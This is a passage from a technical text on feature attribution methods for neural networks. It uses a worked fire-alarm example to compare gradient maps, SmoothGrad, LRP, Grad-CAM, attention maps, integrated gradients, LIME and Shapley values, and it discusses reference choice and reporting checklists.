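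Completeness requires a fixed reference. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the alarm's relevances must add up to 0.5 if the reference is all zeros but to 1 if it is (0, 0, 0, 1), and no single list can do both. The axioms do not determine which reference, output or features to use. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), there are several Shapley values despite the uniqueness theorem because researchers apply it to different quantities. For example, some retrain the model without the absent features, while others keep the model and average its output over possible values of those features. Axioms can therefore rule out inconsistent methods and, once people agree on what to measure, sometimes determine the relevances.

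### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They organise the field by five choices, and each method involves one or more of them.

| Choice | Question | Example for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Fill in zeros, or draw readings from the log |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | All readings at zero, or the fan running |
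| Path | How do the features change from the reference to the input? | All together, or one at a time |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | Readings within 0.1 of the real ones |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | The score, or its difference from the reference score |

Even the plain gradient, which needs no reference and no rule for absent features, depends on the choice of units. If the alarm measured ventilation from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient for the same fan would be −0.005 instead of −0.5.

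Sarpong and Commey also argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This claim is too strong. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value always agree on a linear model when measured against the same reference, so their disagreement about the alarm at (1, 0.5, 0, 0) shows that the model's score is not linear.

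Their practical proposal is a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution:

1. the model and the exact output explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes made for display;
3. the reference input or distribution;
4. the value function or perturbation distribution;
5. the path or sampling plan;
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those that it doesn't;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the estimated error;
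8. the result of a check with randomised weights or labels;
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that might apply.

The proposed list is short enough to use. The sample entry for a credit-risk model fits in one paragraph. It gives the probability of default as the output, the 14 data columns as the features and 1,000 past records as the reference. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect. A bar chart of the 14 relevances alone would give a loan officer none of this information.

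## Sensitivity to small changes and shares of the score

Many attribution methods work backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, from the score to the features. Some pass back rates of change and so measure sensitivity, or how the score would change if the features changed slightly. Others pass back portions of the score and so measure contribution, or where the score came from. Either kind of map usually takes only one or two backward passes. The two kinds look alike, but they can give very different results when the fire alarm sounds at full smoke.

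### How the score would change

The gradient map gives feature i the relevance

R_i(x) = ∂s/∂x_i

which is the slope of the score s when only x_i changes.

At (1, 1, 1, 1), the alarm's gradient is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). The smoke total is far above the cap, so a slight change in one sensor leaves the score at 0.5. The three sensors therefore get no relevance, although the score would be −0.5 without them. All the relevance goes to ventilation, which lowered the score.

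Researchers call this effect saturation. A network can compute the alarm's cap, min(1, t), as 1 − ReLU(1 − t), where t is the smoke total x1 + x2 + x3 and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. A backward pass multiplies the slopes along the path from the output to a feature. Here these are −1 for the subtraction, the slope of the ReLU, and −1 for the minus sign in front of t. In light smoke, 1 − t is positive, so the ReLU has a slope of 1 and the product is 1. At full smoke, 1 − t is −2, so the ReLU has a slope of 0 and the product is 0, whatever the other slopes are.

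Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function with a single feature. Its value rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 2, yet the gradient at 2 is 0. They argue that saturation makes gradient maps of photographs highlight irrelevant features. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by also using gradients at inputs where the score has not yet flattened.

A gradient of zero is still a correct measure of sensitivity. If sensor 1 read 0.95 instead of 1, nothing would happen.

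Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look grainy, because the slope can vary sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

R_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂s/∂x_i (x + ε_k)

Here ε_k is the k-th of n random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1), the smoke total is 1.2 and the plain gradient gives the sensors 0. With σ = 0.2, the noise pushes the total below 1 in about 28% of the copies. The slope is 1 in those copies, so each sensor gets about 0.28. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the same noise almost never brings the total below 1, and the sensors still get 0. Raising σ to 1 gives them 0.12, but many of the noisy copies contain readings below 0 or above 1, which the sensors cannot produce.

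Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at each input is the average of the original scores over noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore explains the smoothed model instead of the original classifier. A common variant averages the absolute values of the gradients, and its result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a feature's slope is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the same noisy copies. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1), it gives each sensor 0.20 and ventilation 0, because only the sensors' slopes vary.

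Two older methods change the backward pass. Deconvolution sets any negative signal to zero at each ReLU, and guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's output was zero. Both produce sharp pictures, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that they can miss features that lower the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output falls steadily as x2 rises, yet both methods give x2 zero relevance for every input.

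### Where the score came from

The easiest way to turn slopes into shares is to multiply each one by its feature's value:

R_i(x) = x_i · ∂s/∂x_i

In light smoke, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2), gradient times input gives the alarm the map (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), whose values add up to the score, 0.2. At full smoke, (1, 1, 1, 1), the map is (0, 0, 0, −0.5), which adds up to −0.5 although the score is 0.5. The sum is 1 too low because the alarm's formula reduces to 1 − 0.5·x4 at full smoke. The 1 is a bias, a number that a network adds regardless of the input, and it does not appear on the map because it isn't a feature.

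Multiplying by the input therefore does not fix saturation, and it can make relevance change abruptly. At (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0), each of the first three sensors gets a relevance of 0.33. If their readings rise to 0.34, the total passes 1 and their relevance drops to 0, although the score has risen from 0.99 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues describe an upward jump for a ReLU that outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10. Just above that threshold, the output is barely positive, but the input's relevance jumps from 0 to about 10, offset by about −10 for the bias.

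Gradient times input adds up to the score in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying every feature by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Sarpong and Commey write that the model must be linear for this to hold, which is too strict.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was designed to divide up the score from the start. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it for neural networks and some older kinds of classifier. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit j then hands its relevance R_j down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

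R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The contribution z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight between i and j, and z_j is the sum of everything that enters unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. This follows the conservation rule in *What is relevant in a text document?*, under which the relevances in every layer add up to the score of the class in question.

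Relevance is conserved exactly only if the units below receive all of it. A bias that counts towards z_j keeps a share, as in gradient times input. A small denominator can also make the shares very large. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 1 and −0.99, their sum is 0.01 and the rule passes back 100 and −99. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε (epsilon), which absorbs some relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which used LRP on microscope images of tissue, set ε to 1 in the final layers. With that value, the unit above would pass back 0.99 and −0.98, so about 99% of its relevance would disappear.

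Ancona and colleagues prove that basic LRP equals gradient times input when all the network's nonlinear steps are ReLUs. The proof goes layer by layer and assumes that the relevance of unit j equals its activation a_j times the slope of the score with respect to a_j. This is true of the output unit, where the activation is the score and the slope is 1. LRP gives unit i in the layer below the fraction a_i·w_ij / z_j of j's relevance. If j's ReLU is open, a_j equals z_j and the two cancel, which leaves a_i times w_ij times the slope at j. Summing this over all j gives a_i times the slope of the score with respect to a_i. If the ReLU is closed, both methods pass back 0.

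The equality holds only if ε is negligible and biases count towards z_j. Sarpong and Commey require a network without biases, which is necessary only if the user leaves biases out of the denominator. With other nonlinear functions, LRP multiplies by the ratio of a unit's output to its input instead of by the function's slope. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps for such networks concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful.

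### The same function in two networks

Basic LRP assigns the alarm's sensors no relevance at full smoke, so it is no better than the gradient there. In practice, people usually combine several rules. The tissue study used the ε-rule in the final layers and, in the layers below, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Motzkus and colleagues used a similar combination, with a version of the second rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Mixed rules often produce cleaner maps, but the maps can then depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes.

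The alarm's cap is a good test case because there are at least two ways to build it. For any smoke total t that isn't negative, min(1, t) equals both 1 − ReLU(1 − t) and ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1). The one-unit network has a single hidden ReLU and a bias of 1 at the output, and the two-unit network has two hidden ReLUs and no output bias. Suppose we divide the output in proportion to the contributions, letting the bias keep its share, and then divide each hidden unit's relevance among the sensors by their positive weights, ignoring biases. At full smoke, where t = 3, the calculation runs as follows:

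| Step | One-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 − ReLU(1 − t) | ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) |
| Hidden activations | 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Contributions to the output | 1 from the bias, 0 from the unit | 3 and −2 |
| Relevance of the hidden units | 0 | 3 and −2 |
| Relevance of each sensor | 0 | 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 |

Both networks output 1, and they give the same output for every reading the sensors can produce. Yet one map assigns no relevance to smoke, while the other divides the whole output equally among the sensors. Adding the ventilation term gives (0, 0, 0, −1/2) for the one-unit network and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2) for the two-unit network. The second result matches the Shapley values for a reference of zeros, but that match depends on how somebody happened to write the function, and a user who sees only the map can't tell which network produced it.

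The difference comes from ignoring the bias in the hidden layer. The unit ReLU(t − 1) receives 3 from the sensors and −1 from its bias. If the bias keeps its share, each sensor gets −1 from this unit instead of −2/3. Each sensor also gets 1 from the other unit, so its total is 0, as in the one-unit network.

The same holds for the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. If every bias keeps its share, LRP gives the two inputs relevances of 3 and −1 in both networks. Users of LRP on ReLU networks can therefore let the biases keep their shares, which gives maps that don't depend on the construction but have the gradient's blind spot, or redistribute the shares and get maps that do depend on it. Training doesn't solve this, because its random initial values can lead it to either construction.

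### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

An image classifier's late layers hold a coarse grid of positions, each with one number per channel. Class activation maps (CAMs), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, stop the backward pass at the last of these grids and show its relevances as a blurry patch of colour over the image.

The original method applies to networks that average each channel over all positions and feed the averages into a linear layer. The score for class c is then

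z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_kc · (1/P) · Σ_p A_k(p)

where A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, P is the number of positions, w_kc is the weight of channel k for the class and b_c is the bias. The class activation map is the weighted sum at each position, before averaging:

M_c(p) = Σ_k w_kc · A_k(p)

Subtracting b_c from the score, multiplying by P and changing the order of the sums gives

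Σ_p M_c(p) = P · (z_c − b_c)

So the map's values add up to the number of positions × (the score − its bias). For example, if a chest X-ray classifier has a 10 by 10 grid, a score of 2 and a bias of −1, the values add up to 100 × (2 − (−1)) = 300.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017) extends the idea to other networks. It weights each channel by the gradient of the score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero. In a network with the pooling layer described above, the gradient is w_kc/P at every position, so Grad-CAM is the positive part of the class activation map divided by P. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria checked this on eight radiographs in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). After allowing for the factor P, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015,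 compared with a peak value of 31.25.

Because of this identity, a bright map is not independent confirmation of a high score. For these networks, Chapagai and colleagues call the map "a spatial rearrangement of the evidence" that the score already summarises. A doctor who sees a score of 2 and then a map that adds up to 300 learns nothing new from the total. Only the locations of the values can add information. A total of 300 could come from a single position or from 3 at every position, and the score would be the same in both cases.

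The displayed version can hide why a score is low. Suppose one region of the class activation map adds up to 400 and another to −500. The total is −100, which with a bias of −1 makes the score −2. Grad-CAM removes the negative region, and most software then stretches the remainder over the full colour range, so the viewer sees a bright patch for a finding that the classifier rejected.

In networks without the pooling layer, Grad-CAM's averaging can also cancel out gradients of opposite sign. If a channel's gradient is 1 over the left half of the grid and −1 over the right half, the average is 0 and the channel drops out of the map, although it affects the score everywhere. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation at each position before summing over channels, which amounts to gradient times input at that layer.

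*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the dominant spatial patterns from the gradients and combines maps from several layers. On brain scans, the peak of its map fell on the tumour 71% more often than HiResCAM's. This is a good result for locating tumours, but the comparison assumes that the classifier relied on the tumour itself. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on the surroundings, and that a map can't show detail finer than one cell of its grid. In the chest X-ray classifier, a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

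### Attention and relevance in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, update each token's list of numbers layer by layer. In an attention step, a token's update is a weighted average of "values", which are lists computed from the tokens it can draw on. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Software can display them without further calculation, so people may be tempted to read them as relevance scores.

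But each attention weight is multiplied by a value, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much a word contributes. Suppose one token gives a weight of 0.9 to "the" and 0.1 to "not", and that at full weight their values would change the score by 0.1 and −5. "The" then contributes 0.09 and "not" contributes −0.5, so the word with the smaller weight has the larger effect. The weights are never negative, so they can't show that "not" lowered the score, and they are the same for every class. Information also travels outside attention, since each layer adds a token's old list to the new one and processes the result further. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection about an older translation system, in which attention was only one of three ways for an input word to influence an output word.

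Sarpong and Commey review experiments in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions, so the prediction alone does not determine which attention pattern explains it. They also cite a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who treat attention as one plausible explanation without claiming it is the only one. That is reasonable, but most people who view an attention map assume it gives them more than a plausible explanation.

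Attention rollout is meant to account for depth. For each layer, it averages the table of attention weights with a table that connects every token only to itself, which represents the old list that the layer carries over. It then multiplies the averaged tables of all layers together. In one layer, a weight of 0.9 on another token becomes 0.45, and a path through two such layers counts for about 0.20. Rollout uses only attention weights, so in a single layer it would still rank "the" above "not".

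LRP can take the values into account, but its original rules don't fit attention. The layer multiplies the attention weight a by the value v, and both depend on the input. Gradient times input assigns a·v to each of them, so the relevances add up to twice the output. A rule that conserves relevance has to split a·v between them, for example by giving half to each. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, provides rules for attention and for the layers that rescale activations, and much recent work on language models builds on it.

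One reason standard LRP loses relevance is that it passes relevance back only to the tokens, although transformers also receive each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that this omission breaks conservation when the network adds position information to the input. It also constructs a task in which only position matters, so a map of token relevances can't explain the answer. Its method traces the relevance of positions separately through the attention layers and adds it to that of the tokens.

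LRP is also harder to use in practice because someone has to adapt it to each new type of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that software records while a network runs. The algorithm waits until an operation has received all its relevance before passing any on, and it postpones steps it cannot yet resolve.

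Other recent papers use LRP as a component. *CRANE* (2026) traces relevance to individual neurons in multilingual models to find those that matter for a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes the relevance of tokens while an image-and-text model runs, aiming to reduce invented content.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a forecasting paper, multiplies the input by a modified gradient and averages the absolute results over many inputs. It uses this average, which measures contribution, in place of the average squared gradient, which measures sensitivity. The two may rank features differently.

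Class activation maps work less well on image transformers than on convolutional networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) explain in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* that a position in a late layer of a convolutional network still corresponds to a region of the image, because each layer combines only neighbouring positions. Attention can mix information from anywhere in the image, so a position in a late transformer layer need not describe the patch it started from. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly Grad-CAM concentrated on the chest, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over the image. For positive findings, the medians were 1.55 to 1.67 for a convolutional network and 0.98 to 1.21 for a transformer.

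### Changing gradients without changing the probabilities

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised an objection that applies even where nothing saturates. Many classifiers turn their logits z_i into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be any vector at a given input.

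Adding the same term to both of the alarm's logits can change the gradient of the "fire" logit without changing the probability of fire for any possible reading. With a "fire" logit of 10·s and a "no fire" logit of 4, the alarm gives the same probability of fire as in the previous section. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient of the "fire" logit is (0, 0, 0, −5). Adding 5·x4 to both logits makes it (0, 0, 0, 0), so the map is blank. Adding 20·x1 to both instead makes it (20, 0, 0, −5), so sensor 1 dominates.

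*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modifies an image classifier so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer. This radically changes the Grad-CAM map without affecting the output probabilities. According to the paper, LRP and DeepLIFT are vulnerable to the same manipulation.

The objection applies to language models, which use softmax to choose the next token, but not to every classifier. The chest X-ray networks of Chapagai and colleagues compute each finding's probability from that finding's logit alone, so any change to the logit also changes the probability.

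If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also works as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, and that its gradient therefore points towards more typical images. They tested this by training networks on small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that improved or worsened this hidden model of the images. When they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients, networks with a better hidden model lost less accuracy. The gradients of these networks also identified unimportant pixels in an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. The networks may all have relied on similar pixels, and some gradients may just have been less noisy. Even so, the result undermines the idea that a gradient map describes the particular network it came from. Srinivas and Fleuret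 advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

One reply is to explain the probability instead. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that its gradient is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i · ∂z_i/∂x)

The formula subtracts the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, from the slope of one logit, so adding the same term to every logit doesn't change the result.

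The comparison also makes maps more specific to a class. Eriksson and colleagues repeated experiments from a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang, using bird photographs for which a network had a serious second candidate. They considered only the two leading species, and the second had an average probability of 0.288. When they kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second species and blurred the rest, its probability rose to 0.461 with maps computed from logits and to 0.759 with maps computed from probabilities. They reproduced the paper's numerical results but not the look of its heat maps, and they found an error in one of its equations.

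Explaining a probability, however, introduces another form of saturation because, as Lerma and Lucas acknowledge, its gradient tends to vanish as the probability approaches 0 or 1. For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), where the probability of fire is 0.73, the slope for ventilation is −0.98. At (1, 1, 1, 0), where the probability is 0.998, the slope is only −0.012, although ventilation affects the score equally at both inputs. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because g cancels and no softmax flattens the result, but the user then has to choose which class to compare with. *CASE* (2025) chooses the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as their average gradient.

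Srinivas and Fleuret add that gradients which take the softmax into account are also vulnerable, because a tiny, rapid ripple could be added to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. This objection is weaker because the ripple is part of the altered function, and averaging signed gradients over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, would remove nearly all of the ripple's effect.

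Experiments have not settled whether to compute attributions from logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested networks with a planted trigger, so that the location of the decisive pixels was known. In these tests, class activation methods did better with probabilities and path methods with logits, the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas recommend. Results for plain gradient methods varied.

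## Contribution measured against a reference input

Other attribution methods treat some features as absent by replacing their values with those of a reference input, then compare the resulting scores with the original score. The relevance values are then contributions to a difference between two scores, so interpreting them requires knowing the reference.

For the fire alarm, an obvious reference is (0, 0, 0, 0), a room with clear air and the fan off, where the score is 0. At full smoke with the fan running, (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 0.5. Between them, the four main methods of this kind give a smoke sensor three different values for this input and reference.

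### Covering parts of the input

Occlusion sets a patch p of features to their reference values and assigns the drop in score to the patch:

R_p(x) = s(x) − s(x with p at the reference)

The software then moves the patch and repeats the measurement until it has covered the whole input. In a photograph the patch can be a grey square, and in a sensor recording it is a short stretch of time. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier, even one whose inner workings are secret.

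When each patch covers one feature, the alarm's map is (0, 0, 0, −1/2), but a single patch over all three sensors gets a relevance of 1. A technician needs the first result to find out whether the alarm would have sounded with sensor 2 broken, and the second to find out whether smoke set it off.

### Fitting a simple formula

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which finds its linear formula in the following steps:

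1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out superpixels.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of parts to the weighted results.

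The formula is g(z) = b + Σ_i w_i·z_i, where z_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (s(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = e^(−D²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The coefficients w_i are the attribution map.

The alarm has only 16 on/off patterns, so we can use them all. If we weight them equally, each coefficient is the average score with the feature on minus the average with it off. With sensor 1 on, the capped smoke total is always 1. With sensor 1 off, it is 1 in three of the four combinations of the other two sensors, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The full map is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/2), with an intercept b of 1/2. At the input itself, this formula predicts 3/4, but the true score is 1/2. At the reference, it predicts 1/2 instead of 0. A linear formula cannot reproduce the cap,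 so fitting it to all 16 patterns leaves errors at some of them.

LIME's distance weights reduce the error near the input. With σ = 1 and D² equal to the number of absent features, each sensor gets a value of about 0.07 and the formula predicts 0.54 at the input. Reducing σ further brings the sensors' values towards 0, which is the value that single-feature occlusion gives. A smoke sensor's value can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1/4, depending on σ, which has no natural setting.

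This form of explanation cannot capture some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent superpixels can explain. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. For the alarm with equal weights, the formula accounts for 64% of the variation in the score.

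### Averaging over all combinations

The Shapley value also uses all the on/off patterns, but it combines them differently. If v(S) is the score when only the features in group S are present, and d is the number of features, then

R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain feature i. Each weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features are put in random order.

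Sensor 1 raises the alarm's score by 1 if no other sensor is present yet, and otherwise doesn't change it. It therefore contributes only when S is empty, which has a weight of 1/4, or when S contains only ventilation, which has a weight of 1/12, for a total of 1/3. Ventilation lowers the score by 0.5 for every S, so the map is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2).

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single group, the one containing every other feature. They call the estimate unbiased when the covered features are independent of the rest. The alarm is a counterexample, because single-feature occlusion gives each sensor 0 instead of 1/3 even if the sensors' readings are independent.

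*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP and showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with the right weights. For four features, every pattern with one or three features present gets a weight of 1/4, and every pattern with two gets 1/8. The patterns with none or all present get infinite weight, which forces the formula to be exact at the reference and at the input. This removes the error of 1/4 that the equally weighted formula made at (1, 1, 1, 1). The formula can still be wrong for other patterns. With only sensor 1 on, the alarm's score is 1, but the Shapley values give 1/3.

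### Following a path from the reference

Integrated gradients adds up the slopes on the straight line from the reference r to the input x, which Sundararajan and colleagues write as

R_i(x) = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the alarm's four readings rise together and the smoke total is 3α. Each sensor has a slope of 1 until the total reaches the cap at α = 1/3, and a slope of 0 after that. The integral is therefore 1/3 for each sensor and −1/2 for ventilation, the same map that Shapley values give. At each point on the line, the slopes multiplied by the changes in the features sum to the rate at which the score changes, so the integrated values add up to the difference in score.

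In practice, a program computes the gradient at a finite number of points. With 20 equal steps, each sensor gets 0.30 and the map adds up to 0.4 instead of 0.5. With 100 steps, the total is 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual values are informative. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem about this limit for complete and linear methods.

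Completeness lets us report attributions as shares of a score. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one score and all other pairs −3%. Sundararajan and colleagues also found a design fault after seeing that several atoms with different neighbours received identical relevance. The network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

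Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different attributions when features limit one another. Suppose the score is the smaller of two readings, min(x1, x2), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x1 is always the smaller reading, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each reading 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. An engineer looking for the bottleneck would prefer integrated gradients, while the Shapley value suits someone dividing a reward between two partners who both had to contribute.

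Other paths divide the same total differently. If smoke reached sensor 1 before the others, one could switch on sensor 1 first and obtain (1, 0, 0, −1/2), which also adds up to 0.5. Sarpong and Commey describe variants for images that start from a blurred copy and gradually sharpen it, or that choose a path around regions where the slope is low. The straight line has the advantage of treating interchangeable features alike, but the half-darkened photographs it passes through may not resemble anything in the training data.

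DeepLIFT approximates this kind of comparison in a single backward pass. It runs the network on the reference and on the input, records how much each unit's activation differs, and uses the ratio of output change to input change in place of the slope. In the one-unit version of the alarm's cap, 1 − ReLU(1 − t), the input to the ReLU changes from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/3 and every sensor gets 1/3. The two-unit version gives the same result, although the layer-wise rules in the previous section assigned the two networks different maps. DeepLIFT can still give different maps for other pairs of equivalent networks.

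The table sets out the alarm's values at (1, 1, 1, 1), with the kind of question that each map answers.

| Method and reference | Each smoke sensor | Ventilation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of one feature, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | What if this one reading had been zero? |
| Linear formula with equal weights, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/4 | −1/2 | What is the reading's average effect if the others are equally likely to be on or off? |
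| Shapley value, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | −1/2 | What does the reading add on average if the readings switch on in random order? |
| Integrated gradients, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | −1/2 | What does the reading add if all readings rise together from zero? |
| Integrated gradients, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | Why does the score differ from that of one sensor at full smoke with the fan off? |

### Choosing the reference

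The last row of the table uses the same method as the row above it, but a different reference. The alarm's score at (1, 0, 0, 0) is 1, so the map now has to account for a drop of 0.5. Sensor 1 reads 1 from the start of the path, which keeps the smoke total at or above the cap throughout, so only ventilation lowers the score. The map is right for someone comparing two occasions with smoke, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether smoke contributed to the alarm.

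Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to make its "elephant" score zero, and a map measured against that photograph could show traces of the alteration. For text, they use a reference in which every word's embedding is all zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

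A black reference, however, gives black pixels zero relevance, as with the blackbird. Choosing another colour doesn't solve the problem, because a grey reference gives grey pixels zero relevance. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black image is also a statistical outlier for most trained models. It suggests that there may be no single reference that is both consistent for all inputs and close to real data.

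Expected gradients avoids a fixed reference by drawing many references from the data and averaging the maps. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), the method could highlight black pixels in photographs where integrated gradients with a black reference could not. But the averaged map is harder to interpret. If half the references for the alarm are (0, 0, 0, 0) and half are (1, 0, 0, 0), the map is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, −1/2). Its values add up to 0 even though the alarm sounds, because the total is the difference between the input's score and the average reference score, and both are 0.5.

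The choice of reference can reverse the direction of a feature's influence. Sarpong and Commey report that, for the same model and input, most features' contributions can change sign when the reference changes from zeros to average values. They don't regard this as a fault as long as the user states the reference, which is right in principle. But a doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a scan is probably comparing it with a healthy scan, and few heat maps come with a note that the software compared it with an all-black image.

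### Replacing features that are absent

When the reference is a whole population, a method can fill in absent features from all cases (the interventional approach) or, as with the alarm's log, only from cases that match the remaining features (the conditional approach). The two approaches give the same Shapley values if the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

Suppose a lender's records have two columns for income, one from the application form and one from the payroll office. Each is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, the two always agree, and half the applicants have a high income. One model uses the application form alone and computes the score x1. Another computes 6·x1 − 5·x2. Both give every real applicant the same score, namely 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. For an applicant with a high income, the Shapley values are:

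| Model | Interventional (form, payroll) | Conditional (form, payroll) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 6·x1 − 5·x2 | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. In the conditional version, each column determines the other, so whichever comes first in the random order gets credit for the whole rise, and on average each gets half. The unused payroll column in the first model therefore gets 0.25, like the alarm's unconnected backup sensor, whereas the interventional version correctly gives it 0. But in the second model, the interventional version produces values of 3 and −2.5 because it scores applicants whose form and payroll record disagree, and no such applicants exist. Replacing the 6 and 5 with 601 and 600 would make the values a hundred times larger without affecting any real applicant.

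Sarpong and Commey summarise the dispute between the conditional and interventional approaches. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional approach confuses association with causation, and they recommend the interventional approach for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional approach tests the model on inputs that don't occur in the data, and so gives implausibly large values to strongly correlated features.

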